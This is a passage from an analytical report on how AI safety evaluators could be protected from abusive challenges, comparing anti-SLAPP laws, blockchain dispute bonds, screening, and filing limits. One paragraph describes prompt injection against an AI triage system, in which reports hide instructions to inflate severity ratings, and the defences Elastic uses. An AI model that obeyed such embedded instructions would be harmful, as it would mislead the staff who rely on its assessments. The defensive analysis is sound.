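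A rule based on the margin also gives the two sides more to argue about. The evaluator would have to show that the challenge was hopeless as well as wrong, and the developer would spend money arguing that it was reasonable. Katz still thinks the case for at least some such rules is stronger than the case for making every loser pay. These rules put less risk on people with reasonable claims, although the research is limited.

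### Laws that protect critics

Loser-pays rules were already common in Europe when the EU decided that journalists and campaigners needed more protection from abusive lawsuits. The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing 48 abusive proceedings when she was murdered in 2017, according to Agence Europe's *No EU Member State has met transposition deadline for Anti-SLAPP Directive*. Ordinary loser-pays rules evidently don't deter every claimant who wants to silence a critic. The claimant may be rich enough not to mind the bill, and the critic may recover only part of what the defence cost.

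The EU's anti-SLAPP directive, adopted in 2024, lets courts reject plainly unfounded claims early and penalize abusive claimants. Courts can also make an abusive claimant pay the defendant's full legal costs, including any amount above fixed fee schedules, unless those costs are excessive. An AI evaluator could probably use these protections if a developer sued it for publishing a safety finding.

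The directive covers only civil and commercial cases with cross-border implications, as eucrim's *Spotlight Anti-SLAPP Directive Published* explains. It would not cover a French developer suing a French evaluator in France over a purely domestic matter. Borg-Barthet and Farrington, in *The EU's Anti-SLAPP Directive*, call the directive a major step forward but argue that its limitations make stronger national laws essential.

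Many countries haven't adopted even the minimum. All except Denmark, which has an opt-out, had until May 7, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Mysterium VPN's *The EU Built the Shield That Most States Couldn't Be Bothered to* reports that a group of legal scholars counted six countries with the necessary laws in force at the deadline: France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. But Agence Europe reported in a headline that no country had met the deadline. The disagreement may be about whether a partial law counts, since press organisations were complaining at the time that the national measures were incomplete. Granchet's *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français* (2026) reports that France's decree, for example, disappointed defenders of free expression.

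In July, the European Commission began proceedings against 14 countries for failing to report that they had fully adopted the directive. EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026) lists the countries, which include Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Spain still hadn't adopted the directive by November 9, according to El Plural's *La Directiva Europea anti-SLAPP que España no ha llegado a transponer* (2026). An evaluator's protection therefore depends heavily on where a developer sues.

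Most US states have anti-SLAPP laws. Under California's, someone sued over speech on a public issue can ask the court to strike out the claim early, and the plaintiff must then show a probability of winning. A defendant who succeeds can recover legal costs from the plaintiff, but a plaintiff who defeats the request can recover costs only if the request was frivolous or intended to cause delay. This rule favours the defendant, and the early decision reduces how much the defendant has to spend before being repaid.

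The protection is uneven in the United States too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used California's anti-SLAPP law to defeat X's suit, but Media Matters couldn't use Texas's law when X sued it in federal court there, because the federal appeals court that covers Texas had ruled in 2019 that the law doesn't apply in federal cases.

Anti-SLAPP laws also apply mainly to lawsuits, so they generally wouldn't cover a challenge filed through an AI audit scheme's own appeals process. The scheme would need its own rule about costs. The closest existing model may be Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets users take disputes over an online platform's moderation decisions to a certified outside body. Users pay little or nothing to file. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the user loses, the user doesn't have to repay the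 platform's costs unless the body finds that the user manifestly acted in bad faith.

This keeps the process open to people who couldn't risk paying a large company's costs, but it gives the platform little protection from weak challenges. If a user paid €5 to file and the platform spent €100 on fees and staff time, the cost ratio would be 20, as in the running example. The bad-faith exception would help only in obvious cases, because motive is hard to prove. The platform does have one advantage over the evaluator. The body's decisions aren't binding, so a weak challenge can't force the platform to choose between an expensive defence and losing by default.

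Exempting losing challengers from the other side's costs makes sense when an individual challenges a large company, for example after an AI system wrongly rejected their job application. It would be a poor choice for a developer's appeal against a small evaluator, because the developer could lose one challenge after another without paying any of the evaluator's costs.

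## How large a deposit should a challenger post?

A loser-pays rule collects money after a dispute, when an attacker may have none left. A bond is a deposit that the challenger posts when it files and forfeits if the challenge fails. A shell company with $5,000 couldn't post a $38,000 bond, so it couldn't file, and the evaluator wouldn't have to wait a year for repayment. It is hard to choose an amount that stops attackers without also stopping people with good objections. Designers of blockchain dispute systems have studied this problem in the most detail, though their disputes are unusually easy to judge.

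### The smallest bond that deters

Suppose an attacker plans to withdraw before the hearing, and the burden on the evaluator is worth V to it. With a filing cost of F and a bond of B, the attack loses money if

F + B > V.

In this section, B is the bond, as in the blockchain literature, and P is the cost of answering one challenge, which was B in earlier formulas. If the burden is worth $40,000 to the developer in the running example, a $38,000 bond on top of the $2,000 filing cost removes the profit, and a larger bond turns it into a loss. The challenger has to forfeit the bond if it withdraws, since otherwise it could file, wait and take its money back.

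If the attacker wants a concession, it also matters who receives the forfeited bond. If the evaluator receives the $38,000, a $40,000 answer would leave it only $2,000 worse off, so it would concede no more than $2,000, which just covers the developer's filing cost. But if the bond goes to a public fund, answering still costs the evaluator $40,000. A developer that could name its price could demand the full $40,000 and get its bond back as part of the settlement. If the two sides had equal bargaining power, the developer would get only $1,000, because it would lose nearly as much as the evaluator if the talks failed.

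The overseer usually doesn't know V. Three months of extra sales might be worth $10,000 to one developer and $10 million to another. Blockchain designers have therefore based their bonds on how much an attacker could spend and how much damage a delay would do.

### Disputes on a blockchain

Ethereum is a large blockchain on which every transaction is fairly expensive. Arbitrum One is a cheaper network that processes transactions itself and reports the results to Ethereum about once an hour. According to Arbitrum, Ethereum accepts each report unchecked unless someone disputes it within about seven days. People who want to move money back to Ethereum have to wait for that period to end.

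To dispute a report, someone posts a different one. The two sides then repeatedly narrow down the part of the computation they disagree about until one step is left, which Ethereum can check itself. The honest side always wins if it responds to every move in time, but a false report that nobody answers eventually counts as correct.

An attacker can post many false reports under different names, each of which needs an answer. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Arbitrum's current dispute system, considers attackers who try to exhaust the honest side's resources and attackers who only want delay. Every report requires a bond, including the honest side's, because Ethereum can't determine at the start which report is true.

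### The bond that makes defence cheapest

A larger bond means that the attacker can afford fewer false reports, but the honest side has to find more money for its own bond. Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, calculated the best compromise. An attacker with a budget of T can post at most T/B bonds. If each challenge costs P to defeat, the defender needs at most

(T/B)P + B.

This total is smallest when the two parts are equal, which happens when B = √(TP). The defender then needs 2√(TP).

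For an attacker with $1 million and an evaluator that spends $40,000 on each answer, the best bond is $200,000. The attacker can then afford five challenges. The evaluator needs $200,000 to answer them and another $200,000 for its own bond, or $400,000 in total. The table shows the results for other bonds.

| Bond | Challenges the attacker can afford | Cost of answering them | Total with the defender's own bond |
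|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 25 | $1,000,000 | $1,040,000 |
| $100,000 | 10 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| $200,000 | 5 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| $500,000 | 2 | $80,000 | $580,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 | $40,000 | $1,040,000 |

Because of the square root, an attacker with 100 times as much money makes the defence only ten times as expensive.

An AI evaluator would probably not have to post a bond, since it has already published its finding and everyone knows who it is. Its only cost is then the one in the third column, which keeps falling as the challenger's bond rises. The formula therefore no longer gives a best amount, and the only reason to stop raising the bond is its effect on honest challengers.

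The defender must have these totals available during the dispute, but if it wins, it can get most of the money back. Prompt payment would reduce the amount it needs at the start. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), a design for moving funds on and off the Bitcoin blockchain, pays the honest side after each round of disputes, and that money funds the next, larger round. Suppose an evaluator has only $40,000, enough to answer one challenge, and receives an $80,000 bond for each challenge it defeats. It could answer one challenge, then two, then four, then eight. This works only if the evaluator doesn't lose the later challenges by default while they wait.

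### A bond that rises with each challenge

Shoup's formula requires a guess at the attacker's budget. Alvarez and colleagues suggest a bond that rises automatically instead. In the version that Shoup analyses, the first challenge requires a bond of P, the second 2P, the third 3P and so on, so N challenges cost

P × N(N + 1) / 2.

With P at $40,000, six challenges cost the attacker $840,000 in bonds. A seventh would bring the total to $1.12 million, so an attacker with $1 million has to stop at six. Answering those six would cost the evaluator $240,000. If the evaluator also had to post a bond, and the attacker made sure it posted last, it would need another $280,000. The total of $520,000 is more than the $400,000 for the best fixed bond, but this approach doesn't require knowing the attacker's budget. When nobody is attacking, a challenger only has to post $40,000.

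In an audit scheme, this design would let an attacker file three challenges for $240,000 in bonds and leave the next honest challenger having to post $160,000. Arbitrum largely avoids this problem because a computation has only one correct result, so the honest side needs to post only one report, which all honest participants can support. An audit report, however, may contain several unrelated mistakes that different people notice. A scheme could count each challenger's filings separately, but a developer could get around that by filing through other groups.

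### What Arbitrum charges

Arbitrum based its main bond on the cost of delay. A dispute can hold up every withdrawal for an extra week. In October 2024, about $3.4 billion was waiting on the Ethereum side. At a return of 5% a year, delaying all of it by a week would cost users about $3.27 million. Arbitrum chose a bond of 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth roughly $9.2 million at the exchange rate it used.

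A bond based on users' losses deters anyone who gains less from the delay than users lose. It may not deter an attacker who gains more, but users' losses are easier to estimate than the attacker's gain. An audit scheme could set its bond the same way, by estimating the harm if an unsafe model stayed on sale for three more months, although that estimate would be much less certain than a week's interest.

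The bonds also determine the resource ratio, the number of dollars an attacker must spend for each dollar the defender needs. Arbitrum puts its ratio at 6.46, even when Ethereum's transaction fees are very high. The running example has a ratio of 0.05, the inverse of its cost ratio of 20. The evaluator would have to require a bond of about $256,000 to raise that ratio to 6.46.

Raising the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's much further would require far larger bonds. Arbitrum's disputes pass through three levels of detail, with bonds of 3,600, 555 and 79 ETH. At each level, the attacker can make claims that force the honest side to post bonds at the next level down. Each bond has to be several times the one below it to keep the attacker paying several times as much as the defender, and these multiples compound. Arbitrum calculated that a ratio of 1,000 would require a bond of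 about 1 million ETH, then worth $2.56 billion, and rejected it as unreasonable.

Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* instead gives a ratio of 10 to 1, and says about $100 million in bonds would be enough to defend against a $1 billion attack. At 6.46 to 1, the defence would need about $155 million. The 10 to 1 ratio appears to have been a design target, since Arbitrum's longer explanation describes 6.46 as the ratio the system achieves with its actual bonds.

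Arbitrum also limits what the winners receive. It returns their bonds, refunds their transaction fees and gives them 1% of the money it confiscates. The rest goes to a treasury. If winners received everything, an attacker could post both a false report and the correct one, lose to itself and get its money back, so delaying everyone would cost it almost nothing. UMA had a related problem when people encouraged bad proposals so they could dispute them. An evaluator is less able to play both sides, but it might start provoking challenges if it earned more from a failed challenge than it spent on the answer. Paying it only its reasonable costs would avoid that. The panel that decides the challenge shouldn't receive any of the money, because it would then profit from rejecting good objections.

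### Cheaper to defend, easier to delay

A rival system, Dave, requires a bond of only 3 ETH. *Dave* (Nehab, de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) arranges the conflicting reports in a kind of tournament. Each report faces only a few others at a time, so false reports mostly face one another, and doubling their number adds only slightly to the honest side's work.

In their example, an attacker posts a million false reports and loses 3 million ETH. One honest participant can defeat them all with 10 ETH (a 3 ETH bond and 7 ETH in expenses), but it takes about five weeks. They estimate that Arbitrum's system would finish in one week but require about 465,000 ETH. They argue that such high bonds exclude people who want to defend the network independently, and that a rich enough attacker could still outspend the honest side and steal the money Arbitrum holds.

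Shoup, one of the designers of Arbitrum's system, objects that Dave is too easy to delay. One false report costs 3 ETH and adds 1.75 days, and eight add about five days. Whether 3 ETH is too little depends on who is waiting. Shoup estimated that a 1.75-day delay would cost users about 1.4 ETH in an ordinary week, 24 ETH if the attacker targeted a single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH, and about 200 ETH if everyone were trying to withdraw at once. A bond based on the cost of delay can therefore vary more than a hundredfold, depending on which scenario its designer assumes.

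Neither side is neutral, since Nehab and colleagues work for Cartesi, which developed Dave. But both agree that handling challenges in parallel is faster than spreading them out over time and needs much more money. An AI evaluator could work slowly if its finding stayed in force during a challenge, but if the challenge suspended the finding, the delay would benefit the attacker.

Dave's savings would probably not carry over to audits. False reports about a computation can eliminate each other because conflicting reports can't both be right. But ten objections to a safety finding can all be wrong without contradicting one another, so the evaluator would have to answer all ten.

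Another of Shoup's ideas might work better. If there are many false reports, the honest side can answer them all with one mathematical proof that the entire computation is correct. Shoup estimated that this would limit the cost of defence to about 1.8 ETH, regardless of the number of false reports, with a bond of only 0.16 ETH. Suppose an evaluator could commission an independent repeat of all its tests for $200,000, and this would settle every technical objection. It could answer the first four challenges separately and order the repeat when a fifth arrived. It would then spend at most $360,000, which five forfeited bonds of $72,000 would cover.

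### Paying to keep the answer out

Bonds don't help if an attacker can prevent the defender from answering. On Ethereum, a different computer chooses which transactions to include every 12 seconds, and an attacker could bribe its operator to leave out the defender's move. In *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, Berger, Felten and colleagues model this as a series of auctions. In each round, the side that offers more decides whether the move goes through, and pays what it offered.

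A week contains about 50,000 rounds, and the defender needs to win at most 60 of them. To stop the defender, the attacker has to win 49,941 rounds, so it needs about 832 times as much money. A defender with $12 million could therefore hold off an attacker with $10 billion. If about 20 computers chose the transactions in each round and the attacker had to bribe them all, the defender would need less than $1 million.

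The long deadline provides most of this protection. If it were two hours, or 600 rounds, the attacker would need only nine times the defender's money, so defending against $10 billion would take about $1.1 billion. An attacker might obstruct an AI evaluator by hiring away the experts it needs, or by filing just before a holiday. A longer deadline would make either tactic harder, but would also prolong the dispute.

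### Deposits for checking AI models

Some developers have begun to use the same methods to check whether a company ran an AI model as promised. A customer who pays for a large model can't easily tell whether the company substituted a cheaper one. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) requires the company to put up collateral and publish a digital fingerprint of each result. Anyone can rerun the model and challenge the result. The system then freezes the collateral, and the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single operation. If the company cheated, it loses the collateral and the challenger receives a reward.

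Refereeing is harder here than on Arbitrum because different chips round numbers differently and so give slightly different answers. TAO accepts differences within measured limits, and a committee votes on an operation when a simpler check is inconclusive. In tests on three models, no attack designed to change the output while staying within those limits succeeded. TAO also raised no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs. EigenAI, another such service, avoids the problem by standardising the hardware so that an honest rerun gives exactly the same output.

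Yao and colleagues tested only attacks by the company running the model, so their tests don't show how well the system would resist someone who kept challenging honest results to tie up a competitor's collateral. Checking a result takes about as much computing as producing it, but that burden deters only challengers who actually do the check.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, consider damage by AI agents, such as deleting too much of a customer's database. The agent's operator posts collateral in advance. A customer who suffers a loss claims compensation and posts a bond, and anyone who thinks the claim is false can post another bond to dispute it. They calculate how confident a challenger must be for a dispute to be worthwhile. If the challenger's bond is γ times the claimant's bond b, and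 checking the claim costs c, the chance of winning must exceed

(γ + c/b) / (1 + γ).

If a claim carries a $1,000 bond and costs $100 to check, a challenger who posts an equal bond needs a 55% chance of winning to break even. That falls to 40% if the challenger's bond is half as large, and to 18% if it is a tenth as large. Smaller challenger bonds encourage more people to check claims, but they also make it cheaper to dispute honest ones.

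The simulations suggest that having too few challengers can greatly increase losses. Uncompensated losses rose about fivefold when some claims were inflated and nobody disputed them, though the exact figure means little because these were artificial worst cases in made-up units. Bindschaedler and colleagues rely on an existing online arbitration service to make losing challengers pay, and did not verify that this deters frivolous disputes. They also found that an ordinary escrow account held by a trusted company reduced losses just as much as their blockchain did. An audit scheme with a trusted administrator could therefore collect bonds without a blockchain.

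### When the referee can be wrong

Arbitrum can demand a bond worth millions of dollars because an honest participant who keeps responding never loses it. The participant's main cost is the interest the bond could have earned elsewhere. At 3.5% a year, locking up 3,600 ETH for two weeks costs about 5 ETH, which Arbitrum plans to reimburse. But if the referee wrongly rejected 5% of honest reports, the expected loss per report would be 180 ETH, and few people would volunteer.

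A panel judging whether an AI model is unsafe would make mistakes much more often than a computer checking one step of a calculation. If the panel rejected 10% of sound objections, an honest challenger who posted a $200,000 bond would lose $20,000 on average. The 3,600 ETH bond is therefore a poor guide to how large a deposit an audit scheme should require.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' system settles a claim automatically only if reliable records show what happened and a fixed formula gives the payment. It sends claims with missing evidence or subjective payments to arbitration, and it excludes some harms, including damage to reputation. An audit scheme could make a similar distinction. A large bond would be reasonable when a developer claims that the evaluator misread a log or miscalculated a score, because a referee could check that by repeating the work. But whether a score of 40% makes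 a model unsafe is a matter of judgement, and a large bond would punish people for reasonable disagreement.

### Challengers without capital

A bond also affects challengers with small stakes much more than those with large ones. If a challenger goes to a hearing and cares only about winning, filing is worthwhile if

p > (F + c + B) / (D + B),

where p is the chance of winning, c is the cost of the hearing and D is the value of winning. The table compares the developer, which has $500,000 at stake, with a civil-society group to which a correction is worth $40,000.

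| Bond | Chance of winning the developer needs | Chance of winning the group needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 80% |
| $38,000 | 13% | 90% |
| $200,000 | 33% | 97% |

In Shoup's formula, a $200,000 bond minimised the cost of defence. A bond that size would deter almost every objection from the group, but not one from a developer with a one-in-three chance of winning. The group would also have to raise the money before it could object.

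Arbitrum lets people pool their money to post a bond. Anyone can set up a pool to back a report, and others can contribute after running the software to check that the report is correct. The pool posts the bond once it has enough, and contributors get their money back if they win. Arbitrum allows about 6.4 days for this. Pooling works well on Arbitrum because contributors can be sure of winning. A pool for an objection with a 70% chance of success would lose $11,400 of a $38,000 bond on average. Charities might accept that loss, but ordinary investors would want a share of the winnings, and correcting an audit report doesn't earn any. The developer's competitors might contribute, but that would raise the same suspicions about hidden funders that OpenAI had about its critics.

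A scheme could instead set the bond according to the challenger's income. Employment tribunals in Great Britain do something like this on a small scale. They can require a deposit of up to £1,000 from someone who wants to pursue an argument with little reasonable prospect of success, and they must consider what that person can afford. Lower bonds for poorer challengers would let the group bring a challenge while still deterring large developers. But the scheme would have to check who was funding each challenge, as it would if it exempted small groups from paying costs. Income is also only a rough guide to how much someone would gain from an attack. A small start-up with one product might gain more from delay than a much larger company.

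Another approach is to refund the bond unless the challenge was hopeless. Suppose, as in the earlier example of charging only for bad losses, that a panel judges the attacker's challenge hopeless 90% of the time, and does the same 10% of the time for an honest challenge that has a 30% chance of winning. The bond would have to be about $42,200 to cost the attacker $38,000 on average. The honest challenger would lose only $4,220 on average, compared with $26,600 if it forfeited a $38,000 bond whenever it lost. This is much fairer, but the challenger still needs $42,200 upfront.

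A full refund for anyone who withdraws before the evaluator starts work would help people who quickly realise they are wrong. It wouldn't help an attacker who wanted to burden the evaluator, because the evaluator wouldn't have done any work yet. The finding would have to stay in force during the refund period, or the attacker could get a short suspension just by filing.

Refunds and lower bonds for poorer challengers could be combined, but both require someone to assess the challenger or the case. I have found no trial of either in AI oversight.

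### Deposits in court

Courts use two kinds of deposit that resemble these bonds. One is security for costs, which protects a defendant against a claimant who may be unable to pay the defendant's costs if it loses. English courts can order a company to post security if there is reason to believe it couldn't pay. The judge sets the amount in each case and can refuse an order that would stifle a genuine claim. This deals with the shell company without requiring a deposit from every claimant. But the defendant has to apply for the order and argue about the claimant's finances, which adds to the cost of its defence.

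An appeal bond usually protects the winner of a trial while the loser appeals. Under Rule 62 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the loser can delay enforcement of the judgment by providing a bond or other security. The loser can still appeal without providing security, but the winner may then start collecting the money.

These bonds can be too large for the loser to post. In 1985, a Texas jury ordered the oil company Texaco to pay its competitor Pennzoil $10.5 billion. Under the state's rules, Texaco would have needed a bond for more than that amount to stop Pennzoil from collecting during the appeal. Texaco filed for bankruptcy in 1987. Texas now limits appeal bonds to $25 million or half of the loser's net worth, whichever is less.

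An AI audit scheme could likewise treat appealing a finding and suspending it separately. Anyone could challenge a finding without a large bond, but the finding would stay in force unless the developer posted a separate bond to suspend it. If the suspension were worth $50,000 a month and a hearing took three months, a bond of about $131,000 would make the attack unprofitable for a developer with a 2% chance of winning. The civil-society group wouldn't need to post that bond, because it wants a correction and has nothing to gain from delay.

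The evaluator would still have to spend $40,000 answering each challenge, so the scheme might also need a small filing bond. Money also can't make up for some harms. If a finding concerned a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a forfeited $131,000 would do little for the people it hurt, so the scheme should probably refuse to suspend the finding, however large the deposit.

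## Can quick screening separate nuisance challenges from serious ones?

A bond makes every challenger risk money, including those with good objections. Screening is meant to stop weak challenges before the evaluator spends $40,000 answering them. One method is a merit check, in which someone briefly assesses each challenge and rejects the hopeless ones, as courts do under anti-SLAPP laws. Another is an entry requirement that serious challengers can meet more easily than attackers, such as a working demonstration of the alleged flaw. A merit check takes the overseer's time with every filing, while an entry requirement leaves most of the work to the challenger.

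### What a quick check saves

Suppose the evaluator receives 100 challenges, of which 10 are serious. Answering them all would cost $4 million. A $1,000 check on each would cost $100,000. If the check rejects 90% of the nuisance challenges and 5% of the serious ones, an average of 18.5 challenges remain, and answering those costs $740,000. Screening therefore cuts the total cost from $4 million to $840,000, but leaves 5% of the serious challenges unanswered.

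On average, the check saves the evaluator $3.16 million and screens out 0.5 serious challenges. It is therefore worthwhile unless losing a serious challenge does more than $6.32 million of harm. The harm might be that large if, for example, the challenge would have shown that the evaluator had wrongly passed a dangerous model.

The check also reduces what an attacker can extract. A nuisance challenge now costs the evaluator $5,000 on average ($1,000 for the check, plus a one-in-ten chance of spending $40,000), so the cost ratio falls from 20 to 2.5. But a developer that could extract the full $5,000 would still make $3,000 after its $2,000 filing cost. To remove that profit, the check would have to reject at least 97.5% of nuisance challenges.

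The finding should stay in force until a challenge passes the check, so that filing alone doesn't cause a delay. Someone other than the evaluator should probably run the check, because an evaluator that screened challenges to its own findings would save $40,000 with each rejection, whether or not the rejection was right.

### When attackers adapt

These savings depend on attackers not changing their behaviour. The table shows what happens if attackers learn to write challenges that pass the check, or send so many that checking them takes substantial resources.

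| Situation | Nuisance challenges rejected | Serious challenges lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | None | $4,000,000 |
| The check works as planned | 81 of 90 | 0.5 of 10 | $840,000 |
| Attackers learn to pass half the time | 45 of 90 | 0.5 of 10 | $2,280,000 |
| Attackers pass as often as serious challengers | 4.5 of 90 | 0.5 of 10 | $3,900,000 |
| Reviewers respond to better attacks with a stricter check | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 | $740,000 |
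| Attackers add 4,000 worthless challenges, and the check rejects them all | 4,081 of 4,090 | 0.5 of 10 | $4,840,000 |

The stricter check has the lowest total cost, but only because it also turns away three in ten serious challengers (an invented figure). If attackers already pass half the time, making the check stricter saves $1.54 million and turns away another 2.5 serious challenges. That saves $616,000 for each serious challenge turned away, about a tenth of what the original check saved for each one.

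In the flood, checking the 4,000 extra challenges costs as much as answering the original 100 would have. At $2,000 per filing, the flood would cost the attacker $8 million, which makes little sense. If AI cut the filing cost to $100, it would cost $400,000. A serious challenge would also have to wait behind thousands of worthless ones, unless the evaluator could tell them apart without the check.

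### AI as the first reader

AI can make screening much cheaper. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 security reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. An engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to assess a typical report. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI system that makes a first assessment for about $2.

HackerOne, the platform that runs Elastic's bounty, first filters the reports with its own AI. Elastic's system then assesses, among other things, who could realistically exploit the flaw and whether that person already has the access the flaw would give them. A separate AI reviewer evaluates the report before reading this assessment. If the flaw still looks plausible, the system tries to reproduce it on a temporary computer that shuts down after 30 minutes. An engineer makes the final decision on every report.

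On 764 old reports, the system agreed with Elastic's staff 85% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because most reports are invalid. HackerOne's product page *Hai Triage* puts the share at 60–80%. If 80% of the 764 reports were invalid, a system that rejected everything would agree with the staff 80% of the time and find no real flaws.

Elastic doesn't publish the share of valid reports that its system wrongly rejects (the rate set at 5% in the example), but its other figures allow a rough estimate. After several rounds of adjustment on a sample of 300 reports, the system classified 84% of them correctly, and 68% of the reports it accepted were valid. It rejects roughly 70% of reports at the first stage. Out of 100 reports, it would therefore accept 30, of which about 10 would be invalid. It would make 16 mistakes in total, so the other six would be valid reports that it rejected,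 or about a quarter of all valid reports. The estimate combines figures from different groups of reports, so the true rate could be quite different, but nothing Elastic has published suggests that it is as low as 5%.

The engineer who makes the final decision may rescue some of these reports, but might start to skim after approving hundreds of correct rejections. An attacker can also still flood the check, because it depends on human approval. If an engineer spent five minutes on each AI assessment, 4,000 reports would take 333 hours. Bugcrowd's staff also review every submission that its AI has sorted, so the company faces the same limit.

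An attacker could also target the AI. Elastic thinks the most likely attack is a report with hidden instructions to the model, such as an order to raise the severity rating. So it doesn't let the model act outside the system, and it posts the results only as an internal comment for staff. Confident writing can also mislead the model. In more than 30% of assessments, early versions repeated the report's description of the problem without checking it independently. A developer's lawyers could exploit the same weakness by calling a minor quibble a fatal flaw in the evaluator's method.

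An overseer will struggle to learn how many serious challenges its check rejects, because nobody examines rejected challenges further. It could fully answer a random 5% of them. In the example, this would mean answering about four, at a cost of $163,000, with roughly a one-in-forty chance of finding the missing serious challenge. Planting challenges known to be sound would reveal the error rate much sooner, provided they resembled the real ones.

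### Asking for proof

An entry requirement works if it costs serious challengers less than their challenge is worth to them and costs attackers more than the attack is worth. Suppose anyone who disputes a test result must repeat the test and show a different outcome. A challenger who has already found a mistake might spend $3,000 writing up the evidence. An attacker who knows of no mistake might spend $50,000 looking for one and find nothing.

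Bounty platforms increasingly rely on this difference. In May 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects, began requiring a working proof of concept that shows a real effect on security. It now treats a report that only describes what an attacker could do as incomplete. Apple also asks for a working exploit and an explanation of what an attacker would gain from it.

The recipient still has to test the proof, but this often takes little judgement. XBOW, an AI tool that searches for security flaws, reported 285 vulnerabilities through HackerOne and reached the top of its US leaderboard. According to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt credits this to checking findings with fixed, repeatable tests instead of asking a language model whether they were real. HackerOne (2026) offers AI agents that try to build a working demonstration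 from a report. These could save the recipient some work and help serious reporters who have found a flaw but can't write an exploit.

An audit scheme could ask for the same kind of proof when a referee can check an objection by repeating the work. The proof would have to show that the alleged mistake changes the finding. Otherwise, an attacker could search 10,000 pages of test results for one real but trivial error, much as some people sent Google reports of real coding mistakes that no hacker could exploit.

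Many serious objections can't meet such a requirement. For example, a group might argue that the evaluator never tested for an important danger, which a referee can't check by rerunning the existing tests. An outside group may also be unable to repeat a test that the developer can always run on its own model. A strict demand for proof could therefore exclude the civil-society group more effectively than the developer. The scheme could give outsiders supervised access to the model, or accept a precise description of the missing test instead of a result.

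### Limits on how much each person can file

Some platforms also screen challengers by their record. Reports to HackerOne more than doubled after new AI models appeared in February 2026. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee, who runs the company's operations, explains that it uses past results to tell trusted researchers from new accounts that rely entirely on automated tools. Lee also warns against rejecting good reports along with the bad.

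GitHub (2026) announced in July that researchers without a good enough record on HackerOne could make up to four initial submissions while they built their record. It also created an invitation-only programme that pays at least $30,000 for a critical flaw, compared with $10,000 in the public programme. One critical finding or seven minor ones is enough to qualify. This gives researchers a reason to protect their reputation, but a record is less useful when challenges are rare. A developer might challenge an evaluator only once in three years, and a limit of four filings doesn't deter an attacker who needs only one.

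Apple's experience shows how a limit can block a serious report. In June 2026, Apple introduced a cap on submissions and a 30-day cooling-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. The security start-up Bynario then used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in Apple's Mac software in three weeks. One could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario had reached its limit and couldn't report it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Bynario had sent only five reports that year. Researchers can ask for a higher limit, and Apple later contacted Bynario and began reviewing its submissions. A less persistent researcher, or one who didn't speak to a newspaper, might have given up.

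Governments have used similar measures against floods of AI-assisted submissions. Schmitz and colleagues found an explicit government response in 56% of their 84 cases. Officials introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made it harder to submit in 14 and redesigned part of the service in 13. Most of these steps were small. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from commenting on energy policy. A Dutch reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain tax objections. This removed their reason to file in bulk and did not restrict taxpayers.

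Schmitz and colleagues expect fees, in-person appointments and filing limits to stop most floods of filings, and governments can introduce them quickly. But these obstacles deter poor people and those who struggle with technology the most, and may not deter a determined adversary. An overseer that used them could lose many honest complaints while still receiving hostile ones. Schmitz and colleagues prefer preparing in advance, especially by verifying identity online. Verified identity lets a service limit each person's filings automatically, and can make honest applications easier because the service can fill in details the government already has.

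*Flow-by-Flow* bases its screening system entirely on verified identity and doesn't judge a submission's merit. The reasoning is that an AI check makes mistakes that people can learn to exploit, and a human check uses up the time it is supposed to save. Each person may make a limited number of submissions. The preprint server arXiv introduced a limit of this kind in 2026, of two submissions a month.

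A cap on the number of filings encourages people to write longer ones, so the system also scores each filing on features that a computer can count, such as length and number of references. It divides each count by the median from a fixed earlier period and multiplies the resulting ratios, treating any ratio below 1 as 1. A filing twice the median length with four times the median number of references would score 8. Anyone who exceeds the allowance or the permitted score has to spend their own time. In one example, they wait at an office that checks their identity, for up to 16 hours if the score is eight times the limit. The paper uses waiting only to prove that such a system is possible and doesn't recommend it in that form, partly because it would burden disabled people and those who live far away.

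In the paper's simulations, which rest on assumed growth rates, using the allowance and the score together kept reviewers from falling behind for a median of three years longer than only adding reviewers did. This advantage disappeared in most simulations if people learned to evade the score within about six years, and according to the paper, AI might help them do so in one or two. The allowance is more durable than the score, and it helps most where submissions are growing fast.

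Neither part would stop the developer in the running example. It needs only one short filing, which would fall within any reasonable allowance. Even if it had to pay somebody $30 an hour to wait, the wait would have to last almost 1,300 hours to use up the $38,000 it could gain. The paper's own calculation also implies that waiting deters people who file thousands of submissions but not those for whom a single submission is valuable. An allowance would at least stop a developer from filing ten challenges to exhaust the evaluator's budget, provided the scheme could recognise shell companies with the same owner.

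### What EU law lets overseers refuse

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to screen people by their past behaviour. Under Article 23, quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform must temporarily stop processing notices and complaints from anyone who "frequently" submits ones that are "manifestly unfounded". The platform must warn them first and assess each case individually. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* are harsher and let the company expel people from its bounty programme for repeatedly sending false reports, including AI-generated ones that no human has checked.

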